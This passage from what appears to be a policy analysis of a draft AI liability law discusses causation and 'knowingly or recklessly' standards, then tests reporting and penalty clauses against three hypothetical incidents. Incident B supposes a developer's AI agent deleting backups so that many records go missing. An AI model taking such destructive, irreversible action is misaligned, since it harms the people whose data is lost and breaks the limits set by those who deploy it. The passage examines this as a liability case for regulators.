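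A mistaken penalty takes money from a company that did nothing wrong, so the government has to prove more. It must show that the developer's system "caused" the harm, not just "contributed" to it, and it can no longer count people who only may have been affected. It must also show that the developer ignored a specific precaution, a requirement that tells developers in advance what they need to do. The words "knowingly or recklessly" help the clause withstand a vagueness challenge, but they will also let some careless developers escape the penalty.

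Incident A would appear in the study and trigger a report on the second day, but three days of late payments would not lead to a penalty. Incident B would also require a report. Whether it led to a penalty would depend on how many of the 300,000 entries were still missing after 90 days and whether the developer had ignored a required precaution, such as preventing its agent from deleting backups.

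The developer would have to report Incident C once it had reason to suspect the fault, which could be long after the first wrongful rejections. The penalty clause doesn't cover this incident because the government would have to prove how many rejections were wrong, and there is no agreed test for that outside discrimination law. If the reports led to such a test, the legislature could add a third item to the penalty clause.
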